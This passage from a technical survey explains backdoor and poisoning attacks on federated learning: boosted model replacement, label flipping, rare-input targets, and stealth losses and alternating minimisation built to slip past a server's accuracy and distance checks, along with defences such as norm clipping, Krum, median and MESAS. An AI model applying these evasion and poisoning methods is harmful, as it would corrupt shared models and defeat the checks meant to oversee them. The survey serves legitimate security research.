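$$\delta_a=\frac{n}{\eta}(X-\theta_t)-\sum_{i\neq a}\delta_i\;\approx\;\frac{n}{\eta}(X-\theta_t).$$

The boosting factor $n/\eta$ is again one divided by the client's weight. The approximation drops the honest clients' updates, which is justified only if those updates roughly cancel out.

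The image experiment used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round and a boosting factor of 100. The backdoor made the model label cars as birds if the image had a certain feature, either green paint, racing stripes or a striped wall in the background. The attacker therefore didn't have to edit any image to trigger it. In a second experiment, about 80,000 Reddit users served as clients training a word predictor, and the attacker chose which word the model should predict at the end of a sentence such as "pasta from Astoria is".

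One malicious client, selected for one round, immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without affecting the main task. Backdoor accuracy then declined gradually as honest clients continued training. Backdoors that used common sentences faded sooner, but even a fairly poor one worked for more than 20 rounds. The attacker could also plant ten sentences in a single update, with at least 90% accuracy on each, while lowering main-task accuracy by less than one percentage point.

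#### Why replacement needs a model near convergence

Early in training, all clients are learning the same common patterns, so their updates are large and point in similar directions. Together, these updates push the global model away from $X$. In later rounds, the updates mostly reflect quirks of each client's data and largely average out.

A second problem is that replacement boosts the whole update, including the part that comes from ordinary learning. Suppose normal training would raise some parameter by 0.5 at each of the ten clients in the earlier example. In an honest round, the global model moves by 0.5. If one client boosts its update by ten, it contributes 0.5 instead of 0.05, the other nine contribute 0.45, and the parameter moves by 0.95, almost twice as far as it should. This overshoot is small once the model has nearly converged, because ordinary training then changes the parameters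 very little.

Bhagoji and colleagues avoid this by boosting only the malicious part. In their basic attack that is the entire update, since the attacker trains on nothing but the target image. In a later version the attacker also trains on honest data, to make the update less conspicuous, but applies the factor $\lambda$ only to the loss on the target:

$$\lambda\,L(\text{target with false label})+L(\text{honest local data}).$$

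They write that replacement is ineffective before the model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that it works in any round but works better near convergence, and their own test fits this view. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors that they planted very early tended to disappear quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time, so "near convergence" covered most of the run. Some systems also keep training after deployment, which gives an attacker more chances to be selected.

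Researchers disagree about how realistic replacement is. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls it highly effective but less realistic than slowly poisoning many rounds. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, write that the attacker needs near-perfect knowledge of details such as the number of users and the size of their datasets. That requirement seems too strict, because in the word-prediction experiment, boosting factors well below the calculated 100 still gave high backdoor accuracy, and larger ones didn't ruin the model. An attacker who doesn't know $n$ or $\eta$ can raise the factor each time they are selected and check whether the backdoor works.

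Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue in turn that the boosting method of Bhagoji and colleagues amounts to a higher learning rate on the malicious examples. They say this makes the global model forget those examples quickly, so the attacker has to take part in every round. The disappearing misclassifications in the 100-client experiment partly support this. Bagdasaryan and colleagues instead trained the backdoored model at a lower learning rate so that it stayed close to the current global model. However, the two teams used different data and different targets, and a model may relearn the correct label for an ordinary sandal more easily than for a car with a striped wall behind it.

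### Attackers who can only change the data

False data takes effect by changing the participant's update, so an attacker who can write the update directly can do everything a data poisoner can. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, give this as the reason researchers believe that model poisoning subsumes data poisoning.

Bhagoji and colleagues found that poisoning one client's training data had no effect on how the global model classified an image of a sandal. They gave the malicious client up to 1,000 copies of the image labelled as a sneaker, either identical or with slight random noise, and let it train normally. Ten clients shared 60,000 images, so the malicious client had up to about one poisoned copy for every six honest images. In ordinary centralised training, around 50 poisoned examples can be enough for this kind of attack.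 Boosting the poisoned update didn't help the attacker, because it also boosted what the client had learned from its honest images and hurt the global model's performance.

Perhaps extra copies didn't help because a client needs to learn the false label only once. After its local model has memorised the sandal, further copies produce almost no gradient, and the server still divides the result by ten.

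Bagdasaryan and colleagues also compared replacement with data poisoning, which sometimes succeeded but needed far more clients. On CIFAR-10, an attacker using replacement with 1% of the clients matched a data poisoner with 20%. For word prediction, replacement needed only eight malicious clients to reach 50% backdoor accuracy. The paper gives inconsistent figures for data poisoning on the same task, with 400 clients in its introduction and 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, in its results. Both figures are at least 50 times the number needed for replacement. Data poisoning failed to introduce the backdoor with a single client in a single round.

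#### Many clients with false labels

Adding clients is the most obvious substitute for boosting. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) studied attackers who know nothing about the model and only change labels, for example from "dog" to "cat". The server selected five of the 50 clients in each round. The researchers measured recall, the share of dog images that the global model still classified as dogs.

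| Malicious clients out of 50 | Loss of recall for dogs (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 25.4 |
| 15 | 49.5 |
| 20 | 69.2 |

One malicious client did no damage, which is consistent with what Bhagoji and colleagues found. Ten or more did a lot of damage, mostly to the class they targeted. But these attackers only had to make the model worse at recognising dogs, which is easier than making it assign a chosen label to one image with high confidence.

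The damage also depended on the attackers continuing to take part. When they stopped at round 75 of 200, the model recovered quickly and usually ended up as good as an unpoisoned one. In the dog-to-cat attack, final recall was 57.5% if the last round included at least one malicious client and 73.1% if it didn't. The success of a label-flipping attack therefore depends partly on chance if the attacker can't control when its clients take part.

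Malicious clients can make label flipping more effective by choosing labels more carefully. In *Partner in Crime*, Sun, Sugrim and colleagues (2024) had them relabel images from other classes as well as the one under attack. They chose classes whose training updates resembled those of the attacked class, and gave the images labels that spread the probability over several classes. With 5% to 30% of clients malicious, this raised the attack success rate of label flipping by a median of 15.3% to 36.9%. These gains are relative, so a 25% increase would raise a success rate from 40% to 50%.

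#### Targets that honest clients rarely see

The result with 1,000 copies depends heavily on the choice of target. Wang and colleagues targeted what they call edge cases, inputs that are rare in everyone else's data. They collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not appear in CIFAR-10, and labelled them "truck". They also labelled positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Malicious clients implanted the backdoor by training on this data normally, without boosting. Less frequent participation slowed the attack, but even infrequent attackers succeeded if training ran long enough.

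The ten-client example shows why rarity matters so much. Let $v_t$ be how far a parameter has moved towards the attacker's goal, from 0 to 1, and suppose that each client's training moves its own copy all the way to the value that suits its data. If the honest clients have no data that bears on this parameter, only the attacker moves it:

$$v_{t+1}=v_t+0.1\,(1-v_t).$$

The parameter has covered 10% of the distance after one round and 65% after ten. If the honest clients do have relevant data, and that data moves the parameter back to 0, then

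$$v_{t+1}=v_t+0.1\,(1-v_t)+0.9\,(0-v_t)=0.1,$$

and it never gets beyond 10%, however long the attack lasts. Real networks are much messier than this, but the sandal belongs to the second case, since the nine honest clients held thousands of correctly labelled sandals. Dilution alone only slows an attacker who can take part repeatedly. The attack stalls when honest clients keep undoing it.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues support this explanation. The attack weakened when they gave honest clients some of the rare images with the correct labels, although it remained fairly strong when honest clients held half of them. The attack was also weak when the malicious client's dataset contained too few rare examples or only rare examples. The researchers offer the first of these conditions as the reason data poisoning had failed in earlier work.

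#### When more data can replace boosting

A data poisoner can sometimes enlarge its update indirectly, by training on more mislabelled examples. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that this increases the client's loss and produces a larger update. It should work better with many different images than with copies of one, because the client can't memorise them as easily. Limiting how much data each client may contribute is an easy defence, and it proved highly effective. When a few large organisations trained a model together, data poisoning aimed at general damage had no effect even without a defence.

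In some systems, an attacker can achieve everything with false data that they could with a false update. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues proved this in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) for a form of personalised federated learning in which each user has a local model and a penalty keeps it close to the shared global one. The proof assumes that the loss is convex, so it has no misleading local minima, and that users who supply enough data always get a local model that matches their data.

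An attacker who sends false gradients that converge could get the same result by submitting one fixed, false local model. The attacker can then make honest training produce that local model by using it to label a large enough dataset and contributing the dataset. So for any such gradient attack, some dataset can bring the global model as close as the attacker likes to the result of that attack.

In a test on handwritten digits, one attacker faced ten honest users with 6,000 images each and tried to make the model read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack worked with only 2,000 fabricated data points against 60,000 honest ones. It relied on a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the local and global models, which lets an attacker pull the global model as hard as needed by making the local one extreme enough. When the penalty grew only in proportion to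 the distance, each user's pull had an upper limit, and even the attack that sent false gradients failed.

The proof doesn't carry over directly to deep networks. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not its behaviour, so a dataset doesn't describe one unique model. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that the theory essentially still applies if all participants share a fixed network and train only its last layer, and they ran a successful attack of this kind on CIFAR-10. To carry out the attack with data alone, the attacker would have to create inputs that produce chosen values inside the fixed part of the network. Generative models make this possible in some applications.

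## How attackers make a malicious update look normal

Boosting keeps a malicious update from being averaged away, but it can also make the update conspicuous. A server that inspects updates before combining them can reject any that look suspicious. Attackers respond by training the update both to cause the misclassification and to resemble an honest client's update.

### Two checks on each update

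Bhagoji and colleagues define two checks that a server could run. Standard federated learning includes neither check, and both require the server to see each client's update separately. Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the server then can't detect that a malicious update was included or identify who sent it, so the attacker doesn't need to make the update look normal.

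The first check measures accuracy on a validation set, a collection of correctly labelled examples that the server keeps for testing. The server compares two models. One is the current global model plus client $a$'s whole update, and the other is the global model that the server would get by combining everyone else's updates. If $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the share of validation examples that a model labels correctly, the server accepts the update when

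$$\mathrm{Acc}\Big(\theta_t+\sum_{i\neq a}\alpha_i\delta_i\Big)-\mathrm{Acc}\big(\theta_t+\delta_a\big)<\gamma_t.$$

The first term is the accuracy without client $a$, the second is the accuracy of client $a$'s own model, and $\gamma_t$ is the largest shortfall the server tolerates in round $t$. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would admit an update however badly it performed, but the accompanying text makes the intended order clear. The server adds $\delta_a$ without multiplying it by the client's weight $\alpha_a$, so the check measures the full effect of any boosting.

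Setting $\gamma_t$ too high lets malicious updates through, and setting it too low makes the server reject honest clients whose models happen to perform badly. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues add that the server may have no validation data, and that testing a separate model for every client takes a lot of computation.

The second check compares the updates with each other. Let $d$ be a measure of distance between two updates, which in these experiments was ordinary Euclidean distance. The server measures how far client $a$'s update is from each of the others, and notes the smallest and largest of these distances, $R_a^{l}$ and $R_a^{u}$. It also finds the smallest and largest distances between any two of the other clients, $R_{\min}^{l}$ and $R_{\max}^{u}$. Client $a$ passes if

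$$\max\big\{\,|R_a^{u}-R_{\min}^{l}|,\ |R_a^{l}-R_{\max}^{u}|\,\big\}<\kappa_t.$$

The first term compares client $a$'s largest distance with the smallest distance among the others, and the second compares client $a$'s smallest distance with the largest among the others. Both gaps must stay below the server's threshold $\kappa_t$. Suppose the honest updates are between 4 and 6 units apart and $\kappa_t$ is 3.

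| Client $a$'s distances from the others | First gap | Second gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 to 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Passes |
| 20 to 22 | 18 | 14 | Fails, too far away |
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 5 | Fails, too close to everyone |

An attacker therefore can't pass by simply sending something near the middle of all the other updates. Its distances have to be typical.

### Why plain boosting fails both checks

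In the basic attack, the client trains on a single sandal labelled as a sneaker and multiplies the resulting update by ten. This training does nothing to preserve the model's ability to recognise other clothes, and the multiplication magnifies any damage. Averaging cancels the multiplication, so the global model is hardly damaged, but the server checks the update's accuracy before averaging. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, the malicious client's model never came within ten percentage points of the global model's accuracy.

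The boosted update also had more entries close to zero than an honest one, and the rest covered a narrower range, even after the attacker had made the update ten times larger. This is because the attacker took only five optimisation steps on one image, while an honest client trains on about 6,000 varied images. The malicious update also got closer to the honest ones from round to round, while the honest updates stayed about as far apart from each other. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that a server using these checks could detect plain boosting in every round.

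### Putting stealth into the loss

Since the attacker controls its own training, it can add a penalty for each thing that the server measures. The first stealthy attack by Bhagoji and colleagues looks for the update $\delta_a$ that minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\lambda\,L(\text{target with false label};\ \theta_t+\delta_a)\;+\;L(D_a;\ \theta_t+\delta_a)\;+\;\rho\,\big\|\delta_a-\bar\delta_{t-1}\big\|_2.$$

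The boosted malicious loss and the ordinary loss on the client's honest data $D_a$ are the same as in the last section. Training on honest data keeps the model accurate enough to pass the first check. The new third term penalises the update's distance from $\bar\delta_{t-1}$, the weighted sum of the other clients' updates in the previous round. The attacker uses the previous round because it can't see the other clients' current updates. The weight of this penalty is $\rho$.

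The distance penalty is useful even when a client's update does well on the validation set. Two equally accurate networks can have quite different parameters, so an accurate update can still look very different from the other clients' updates.

With $\lambda=10$ and $\rho=0.0001$, the global model still misclassified the sandal. If the server allowed accuracy to fall short by up to ten percentage points, it would have accepted the malicious update in 10 of 15 rounds, compared with none for plain boosting. The malicious update's distances from honest updates were also close to normal. But the update would have failed the accuracy check in the other five rounds, so a server that banned clients after one failed check would have removed the attacker.

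The parts of a summed loss may have very different sizes, which makes it hard to reduce them all. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2023) gives the example of a main loss of 10 and two stealth losses of 1 and 0.0001. Lowering the smallest loss barely changes the total, so training reduces the others and leaves that disguise unfinished. A more capable attacker can rescale the stealth losses at the start so that each counts as much as the main one.

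### Constrain-and-scale

Bagdasaryan and colleagues developed a similar loss independently. They call their method constrain-and-scale, and its loss has the form

$$\beta\,L_{\text{task}}+(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{anomaly}}.$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ measures errors on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples. In the image experiments, 20 of the 64 images in each batch were backdoor examples. $L_{\text{anomaly}}$ can be any measure that the attacker expects the server to use, such as distance from the global model. $\beta$ sets the balance between performance and stealth. The attacker starts from the current global model, trains until the backdoor loss is low enough, and then multiplies the whole update by the boosting factor.

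The two methods apply the boost at different points. Bhagoji and colleagues boost the malicious loss during training, so the server inspects the update as training produced it. In constrain-and-scale, the attacker trains for stealth first and boosts the update afterward. Multiplying an update by 100 keeps its direction but makes it 100 times longer, which can make it easier to detect. To stay hidden, the attacker may have to use a smaller factor, which weakens the backdoor.

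Against a server that checks only the size of updates, a simpler method called train-and-scale works better. The attacker trains the backdoored model $X$ without any stealth penalty and then picks the factor that brings the update exactly up to the permitted size $S$:

$$\lambda=\frac{S}{\|X-\theta_t\|_2}.$$

Unconstrained training makes the largest changes to the parameters that matter most for the backdoor, so the attack depends less on boosting. If the server keeps its limit on update size, $S$, secret, the attacker can estimate it by training several honest models and measuring their updates, because the server can't set the limit much lower than the size of honest updates without rejecting honest clients. An attacker who controls several clients can also find the limit by having one send increasingly large updates until the server bans it.

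An attacker who controls several clients can split the malicious update among them so that each client's update stays below the size limit. When the attacker controlled five of the 100 clients in a round, the malicious updates looked normal in size and the backdoor still reached 50% accuracy.

The choice of backdoor also affects how large the update has to be. Making a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" required an update of length 53.3. With "tastes" in place of "is", the required length fell to 26.7, because "tastes" is a much rarer word and the model has less to unlearn. With "palatable" in place of "delicious", it rose to 89.5. An attacker with no preference about which sentence to poison can halve the size of the update by choosing an easier one.

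Constrain-and-scale is more useful when the server measures something other than size, such as the angle between each submitted model and the previous global model. Boosting makes this angle unusual, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues included the angle in the loss as $L_{\text{anomaly}}=1-\cos(X,\theta_t)$. The attack then achieved higher backdoor accuracy than train-and-scale while keeping the submitted model similar to the global one. Comparing the updates' directions with each other didn't help the server, because even honest updates were almost at right angles to one another.

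### Alternating minimisation

The summed loss got past the accuracy check in only two thirds of the rounds, so Bhagoji and colleagues tried separating the malicious goal from the stealth goal. In alternating minimisation, the client works on each goal in turn. It starts from the current global model, $w_0=\theta_t$, and repeats a cycle of three steps. In cycle $k$:

1. The client trains briefly on the target with the false label, starting from $w_{k-1}$. This gives a small change $\tilde\delta_k$.
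2. It boosts that change and applies it, which gives the model $w_{k-1}+\lambda\tilde\delta_k$.
3. Starting from there, it takes several steps to lower the stealth loss, which is the ordinary training loss plus the distance penalty. The result is $w_k$.

The client stops when both losses are low enough and sends the difference between its final model and $\theta_t$. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack used ten cycles, a boosting factor of 10, and ten stealth steps for every malicious step.

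The boosted jump in step 2 moves the model a long way towards the false label and damages its accuracy. The stealth steps then repair the damage without undoing the misclassification. They can do this because a neural network has many parameters, and the stealth loss depends on some more than others. The stealth steps mostly reverse changes that hurt accuracy or increase the distance, and leave others nearly untouched. Over several cycles, the misclassification comes to rely on changes that have little effect on the server's checks.

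#### A two-parameter illustration

An invented example with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, shows this effect. It leaves out the server and the other clients. Both parameters start at 0, and the losses are

$$M=\tfrac12(x+y-1)^2,\qquad S=\tfrac12y^2+0.01x^2.$$

The malicious loss $M$ is zero whenever $x+y=1$, so the attacker can reach its goal by changing either parameter. The stealth loss $S$ rises quickly with $y$ and very slowly with $x$. The attacker would do best to put nearly all of the change into $x$, but the gradient of $M$ is the same for both parameters, so following it alone would change them equally.

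Let each malicious step have a step size of 0.1 and a boosting factor of 5. At the starting point, ordinary training would raise both parameters, $x$ and $y$, by 0.1, so the boosted step raises both by 0.5. The attacker then takes three stealth steps with a step size of 0.5. Each halves $y$ but lowers $x$ by only 1%.

| Stage | $x$ | $y$ | Malicious loss | Stealth loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
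| Cycle 1, boosted malicious step | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.128 |
| Cycle 1, three stealth steps | 0.485 | 0.063 | 0.102 | 0.004 |
| Cycle 2, boosted malicious step | 0.711 | 0.289 | 0 | 0.047 |
| Cycle 2, three stealth steps | 0.690 | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.005 |

After the first cycle, $x+y$ is 0.55, just over halfway to the goal. The second malicious step adds the remaining 0.45, again split evenly between $x$ and $y$, and the stealth steps then remove most of what went into $y$. The sum is now 0.73, and the stealth loss has hardly risen.

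These two cycles took eight steps. If the attacker instead takes eight steps of size 0.1 on the single loss $5M+S$, it ends at $x=0.62$ and $y=0.34$. It has almost reached the malicious goal, but the stealth loss is 0.062, about eleven times as high as with alternation. Larger steps wouldn't help, because the boosted malicious term is so steep that training diverges at a step size of 0.2. When the two losses are summed, this limit on step size also slows progress on stealth.

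Minimizing the summed loss in enough small steps would also reach a good solution, near $x=0.98$ and $y=0.02$. But in this example, alternating lets the attacker choose the size and number of steps for each goal separately and reach a usable compromise quickly. Speed matters in federated learning because a client has limited time in each round and starts the next from a different global model.

The separation isn't complete in the real attack. The stealth loss still adds the ordinary training loss to the distance penalty, with the same $\rho=0.0001$ as before, so one can still outweigh the other.

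### Results and limits

On Fashion-MNIST with ten clients, alternating minimisation caused the intended misclassification, and the malicious client's own model was nearly as accurate as the global one. The distances between the malicious update and honest updates followed the range of distances among honest updates and sometimes overlapped it. The penalty on distance contributed to this. Without the penalty, alternating minimisation made the distribution of changes in the update only somewhat more normal.

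On Adult Census, the attack left the global model less confident in the false prediction than plain boosting did, with a confidence of about 0.7. It also reduced the model's overall accuracy less, to 84%, compared with about 80% under plain boosting.

Alternating minimisation also avoided the loss of accuracy that plain boosting caused when the attacker targeted ten Fashion-MNIST images at once. It achieved the malicious goal while the global model still converged, because the stealth steps include ordinary training on clean data.

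The method worked less well with 100 clients. The attacker still planted the misclassification, but its model was only somewhat more accurate than with plain boosting. Each client had about 600 of the 60,000 images, a tenth of what the malicious client had before, and the stealth steps rely on that honest data to repair the model. Bhagoji and colleagues leave open whether data augmentation, which creates altered copies of existing images, could make up for the shortage.

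An attacker who can write any update doesn't need much data to cause harm but does need good data to hide it, which partly reverses the usual advantage of model poisoning over data poisoning. Someone who breaks into a phone with few useful examples on it may therefore fully control the update and still struggle to make it look normal.

### Estimating the other clients' updates

The attacker needs to know roughly what the other clients are sending, both to imitate them and to predict where they will move the global model. As with plain boosting, it subtracts its own contribution from the global model's last change. If several rounds have passed since the server last selected client $a$, in round $t'$, the attacker averages over them:

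$$\hat\delta=\frac{\theta_t-\theta_{t'}-\alpha_a\,\delta_a^{(t')}}{t-t'}.$$

If a parameter has risen by 1.3 in four rounds and the attacker's earlier update accounts for 0.5 of that, the other participants have together added about 0.2 per round. The attacker uses this estimate to predict the next global model, then trains from that prediction.

This helped the stealthy attack more than plain boosting. The table gives the global model's confidence that the sandal is a sneaker.

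| Round | Plain boosting | Plain boosting with estimate | Alternating minimisation | Alternating minimisation with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Stealth slowed the attack. In round 3, alternating minimisation reached a confidence of 0.34 without an estimate of the honest clients' updates and 0.89 with one, while plain boosting reached 0.93 without one. The estimate helped plain boosting less, but plain boosting also had less room for improvement. Another reason may be that the stealth steps remove part of the malicious change, so the honest clients can more easily undo the rest and anticipating their updates helps more. Bhagoji and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that confidence was high from round 2, which doesn't fit either of the figures for that round.

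The estimate depends on the attacker participating regularly. In the experiments with ten clients, the attacker took part in every round, so its information was only one round old. With 100 clients and ten places per round, a client is selected once every ten rounds on average. After a gap that long, the average of past updates may not predict the next one well, especially early in training, when updates change quickly.

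### How far the stealth extends

Bhagoji and colleagues write that alternating minimisation achieves "complete stealth with respect to both properties". In their introduction, they claim only that the update avoids detection in almost all rounds. Both claims cover only the two checks that the researchers chose and wrote into the attacker's loss. The image model had only three layers, the census model was also a simple network, and every client's data came from the same distribution.

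#### Uneven data

A malicious update is easier to spot when clients hold similar data, but real clients' data varies much more. *GuardFed* (2025) notes that these natural differences can mask malicious behaviour, particularly when attackers make small changes, and that this makes many defences much weaker.

Accuracy checks can fail because honest clients sometimes submit inaccurate models too. Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran 100 rounds of ordinary training on unevenly distributed images, starting from a global model with 91% accuracy. Of the 100 honest clients, 28 submitted at least one model with 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. A server that rejected every such update would lose many legitimate contributions.

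But splitting the data evenly among clients also helped the attacker. Its clean images came from the same distribution as the server's validation set, so training on them reliably let it pass the accuracy check. A malicious client whose photographs were nearly all of shoes would have had more trouble restoring its model's accuracy on coats and shirts. The experiments therefore don't show whether alternating minimisation would be easier or harder to detect in a realistic system.

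#### Other statistics of the same update

A server can check properties that the attacker's stealth loss leaves out. In the published version of their paper, Bhagoji and colleagues suggest comparing weight distributions, which contain more information than a single distance.

Krauß and Dmitrienko built a defence called MESAS around this idea. It takes six measurements of each client's model:

- its distance from the global model
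- the angle between the two
- how many parameters have increased
- the variance of the parameters
- the largest change to any parameter
- the smallest change that isn't zero

The server takes these measurements for the whole model and for each layer, and tests whether the clients' values are spread evenly around the median. If they aren't, it splits the clients into two groups and discards the smaller one, then repeats this until the remaining values pass the test. Discarding the smaller group assumes that most clients are honest.

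An attacker can't just add all six measurements to its loss. The number of parameters that increased is a whole number, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. The gradient of the largest change affects only one parameter at a time, and as the attacker reduces that change, another may become the largest. The measurements also interact. For example, shortening an update to fix its distance alters the angle between the client's model and the global one. Alternating minimisation would have the same problems, since its stealth steps also follow gradients. The attacker would have to correct some parameters by hand after training, and each correction could disturb the backdoor or another measurement.

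Krauß and Dmitrienko tested MESAS on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, ResNet-18, and 20 clients, nine of them malicious. In one experiment, the attackers trained their models so that their distances matched those of honest models. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on 83.7% of images with the trigger. With MESAS, it worked on 1.9%, the same as when only honest clients contributed. Matching the distances also lowered the undefended global model's accuracy to 49.2%, compared with 63.6% for honest clients alone, which made the attack easier to notice.

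FoolsGold, an earlier defence that compares the directions of updates in the last layer, did equally well in that experiment. When the attackers increased their share of poisoned data and replaced their last layer with one from an honestly trained model, FoolsGold failed but MESAS still removed the backdoor. These attackers combined their goals in one loss, so the results are only indirect evidence about alternating minimisation.

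*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) revises the accuracy check. The server measures each client's loss on synthetic data that it generates, so it doesn't need a real validation set. In one version, it flags every client whose loss is at or above the median. This catches malicious clients that are only slightly worse than average, which a ten-point tolerance would miss, but it also flags many honest clients. In *GShield* (2025), the server instead learns what honest updates normally look like from the similarities between them, without assuming that all clients have similar data.

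#### Looking at the global model

Some defences examine the result of the round as well as the individual updates. In *Siren* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2021), each client sets aside some of its data, tests the global model on it and raises an alarm if accuracy is poor. The server considers these alarms along with the updates and their accuracy. This should help against attacks that reduce accuracy overall, but a global model that misclassifies one sandal and is otherwise accurate would give most clients no reason to raise an alarm.

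Explanations of the model's decisions may not reveal the attack either. Bhagoji and colleagues applied several techniques that highlight which parts of an image influenced a classification. The resulting pictures for a poisoned and an unpoisoned global model were almost impossible to tell apart by eye, but the comparison was informal and used only a few images.

#### Behaviour over several rounds

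Each of the two original checks examines a single round, whereas a defence called FLDetector compares a client's updates over time. An honest client computes every update from the same local data, so its updates should change predictably as the global model changes. A malicious client that constructs its updates another way may break this pattern. Alternating minimisation ties each update to the other clients' previous average, but its loss has no term for consistency with the attacker's own earlier updates.

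An attacker who knows about this check can also adapt to it. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) presents an attack that keeps each malicious client's updates consistent from round to round, which makes FLDetector ineffective.

The attacker can also behave honestly most of the time. Twarakavi and Nadendla (2026), in *StratFL*, study attackers who send poisoned updates only occasionally, and write that traditional defences fail to contain them. They model this as a repeated game in which the server and the attacker can't observe each other's actions and both revise their beliefs over the rounds. Waiting between poisoned updates gives the server fewer suspicious updates to find, but it also gives honest clients more time to undo the damage. How long the attacker can wait depends on how long the planted behaviour lasts without reinforcement.

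## Defences at the server and attacks at realistic scale

A server can limit how much any single update changes the global model without working out which client is malicious. Robust aggregation does this by replacing the plain average with another rule for combining updates. Such rules remove most of what an attacker gains from boosting, so the attack's success depends more on how many clients the attacker controls and which inputs it targets. Researchers disagree about how many clients a real attacker could control and whether that would be enough to succeed.

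### Three limits on a single update

Suppose a round has five clients with equal amounts of data, and consider a single parameter. The four honest clients send −0.6, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The attacker wants the parameter to rise by 1, so it boosts its update fivefold and sends 5. Under federated averaging, the parameter rises by 0.92.

#### Norm clipping

In norm clipping, the server shortens every update that is longer than a limit $M$ and then averages as usual:

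$$\delta_i\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\delta_i}{\max\big(1,\ \|\delta_i\|_2/M\big)}.$$

This changes an update's length but not its direction. With $M=5$, the two-parameter update (30, 40), of length 50, becomes (3, 4). In the five-client example with $M=0.6$, the attacker's 5 becomes 0.6, the honest updates stay the same, and the parameter rises by only 0.04. Sending 50 or 5,000 would give the same result. Whatever the boosting factor, one client can contribute at most $\alpha_a M$ per round, so the attacker can gain more influence only by controlling more clients or taking part in more rounds.

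#### Krum

Krum picks one client's update and discards the rest. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ updates are malicious, with $n\ge 2f+3$. It scores each update by the sum of its distances to the $n-f-2$ closest updates, then applies the update with the lowest score.

With five clients and $f=1$, each score adds up the distances to the two nearest updates.

| Update | Score if the attacker sends 5 | Score if the attacker sends 0.2 |
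|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | **0.5** | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The attacker's | 9.6 | **0.2** |

Krum discards the boosted update and applies 0.1. But if the attacker sends 0.2, which sits between two honest updates, Krum selects it and the parameter rises by the full 0.2. Under averaging, the same update would have contributed only 0.04. Because Krum doesn't divide the selected update by the number of clients, the attacker doesn't need heavy boosting, which Krum would reject anyway.

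#### Coordinate-wise median

The server can also take the median of the clients' values for each parameter separately. If the attacker sends 5, the values in order are −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 5, and the median is 0.1. The attacker can move the median anywhere between −0.2 and 0.1 by choosing its value, but boosting can't push it outside that range because the two middle honest values set the limits.

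The next table gives the change in the parameter under each rule.

| Rule | Attacker sends 0.2 | Attacker sends 5 | Attacker sends 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.04 | 0.92 | 9.92 |
| Norm clipping, $M=0.6$ | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Krum | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

### Targeted attacks on Krum and the median

Krum and the median come from research on Byzantine clients, which may send anything. Both rules are proven to let training converge despite such clients, but only under conditions that neural networks generally don't meet. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that a targeted attacker also wants training to converge, since a model that is bad at everything would reveal the attack. They tested both rules with ten clients and the same sandal image as before.

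| Rule | Attack | Boosting factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Plain targeted attack | 2 | Krum selected the malicious update in 34 of 40 rounds, and overall accuracy collapsed |
| Krum | Alternating minimisation | 2 | Krum selected it in 26 of 40 rounds, and the model misclassified the sandal but stayed accurate otherwise |
| Median | Plain targeted attack | 1 (none) | Confidence in the false label was close to 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds, and the model stayed accurate otherwise |
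| Median | Alternating minimisation | Not given | The attack failed |

Krum preferred the plain attack even though it made no attempt at stealth, probably because its update was short. If honest updates all have length $L$ and are nearly at right angles to each other, as in the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, any two of them are about $1.4L$ apart. An update close to zero is only about $L$ from each of them, so it gets a better score than any honest one. The plain attack still did not achieve its aim, because Krum kept replacing everything learned in a round with an update trained on one image of a sandal. Alternating minimisation avoided this because its stealth steps include ordinary training.

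Bhagoji and colleagues don't explain why alternating minimisation failed against the median. The stealth steps may leave the misclassification dependent on large changes to a few parameters. Such changes hardly affect the update's total distance from the other updates, but the median limits each parameter separately and would remove them. Whatever the reason, hiding an attack from one rule can weaken it against another, so an attacker benefits from knowing which rule the server uses.

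### Backdoors on common and rare inputs

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested model replacement under conditions closer to a real deployment. Each of the 3,383 clients held about 100 images of one person's handwritten digits, and the server selected 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain people's 7s as 1s. Unlike in earlier work, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of those 7s.

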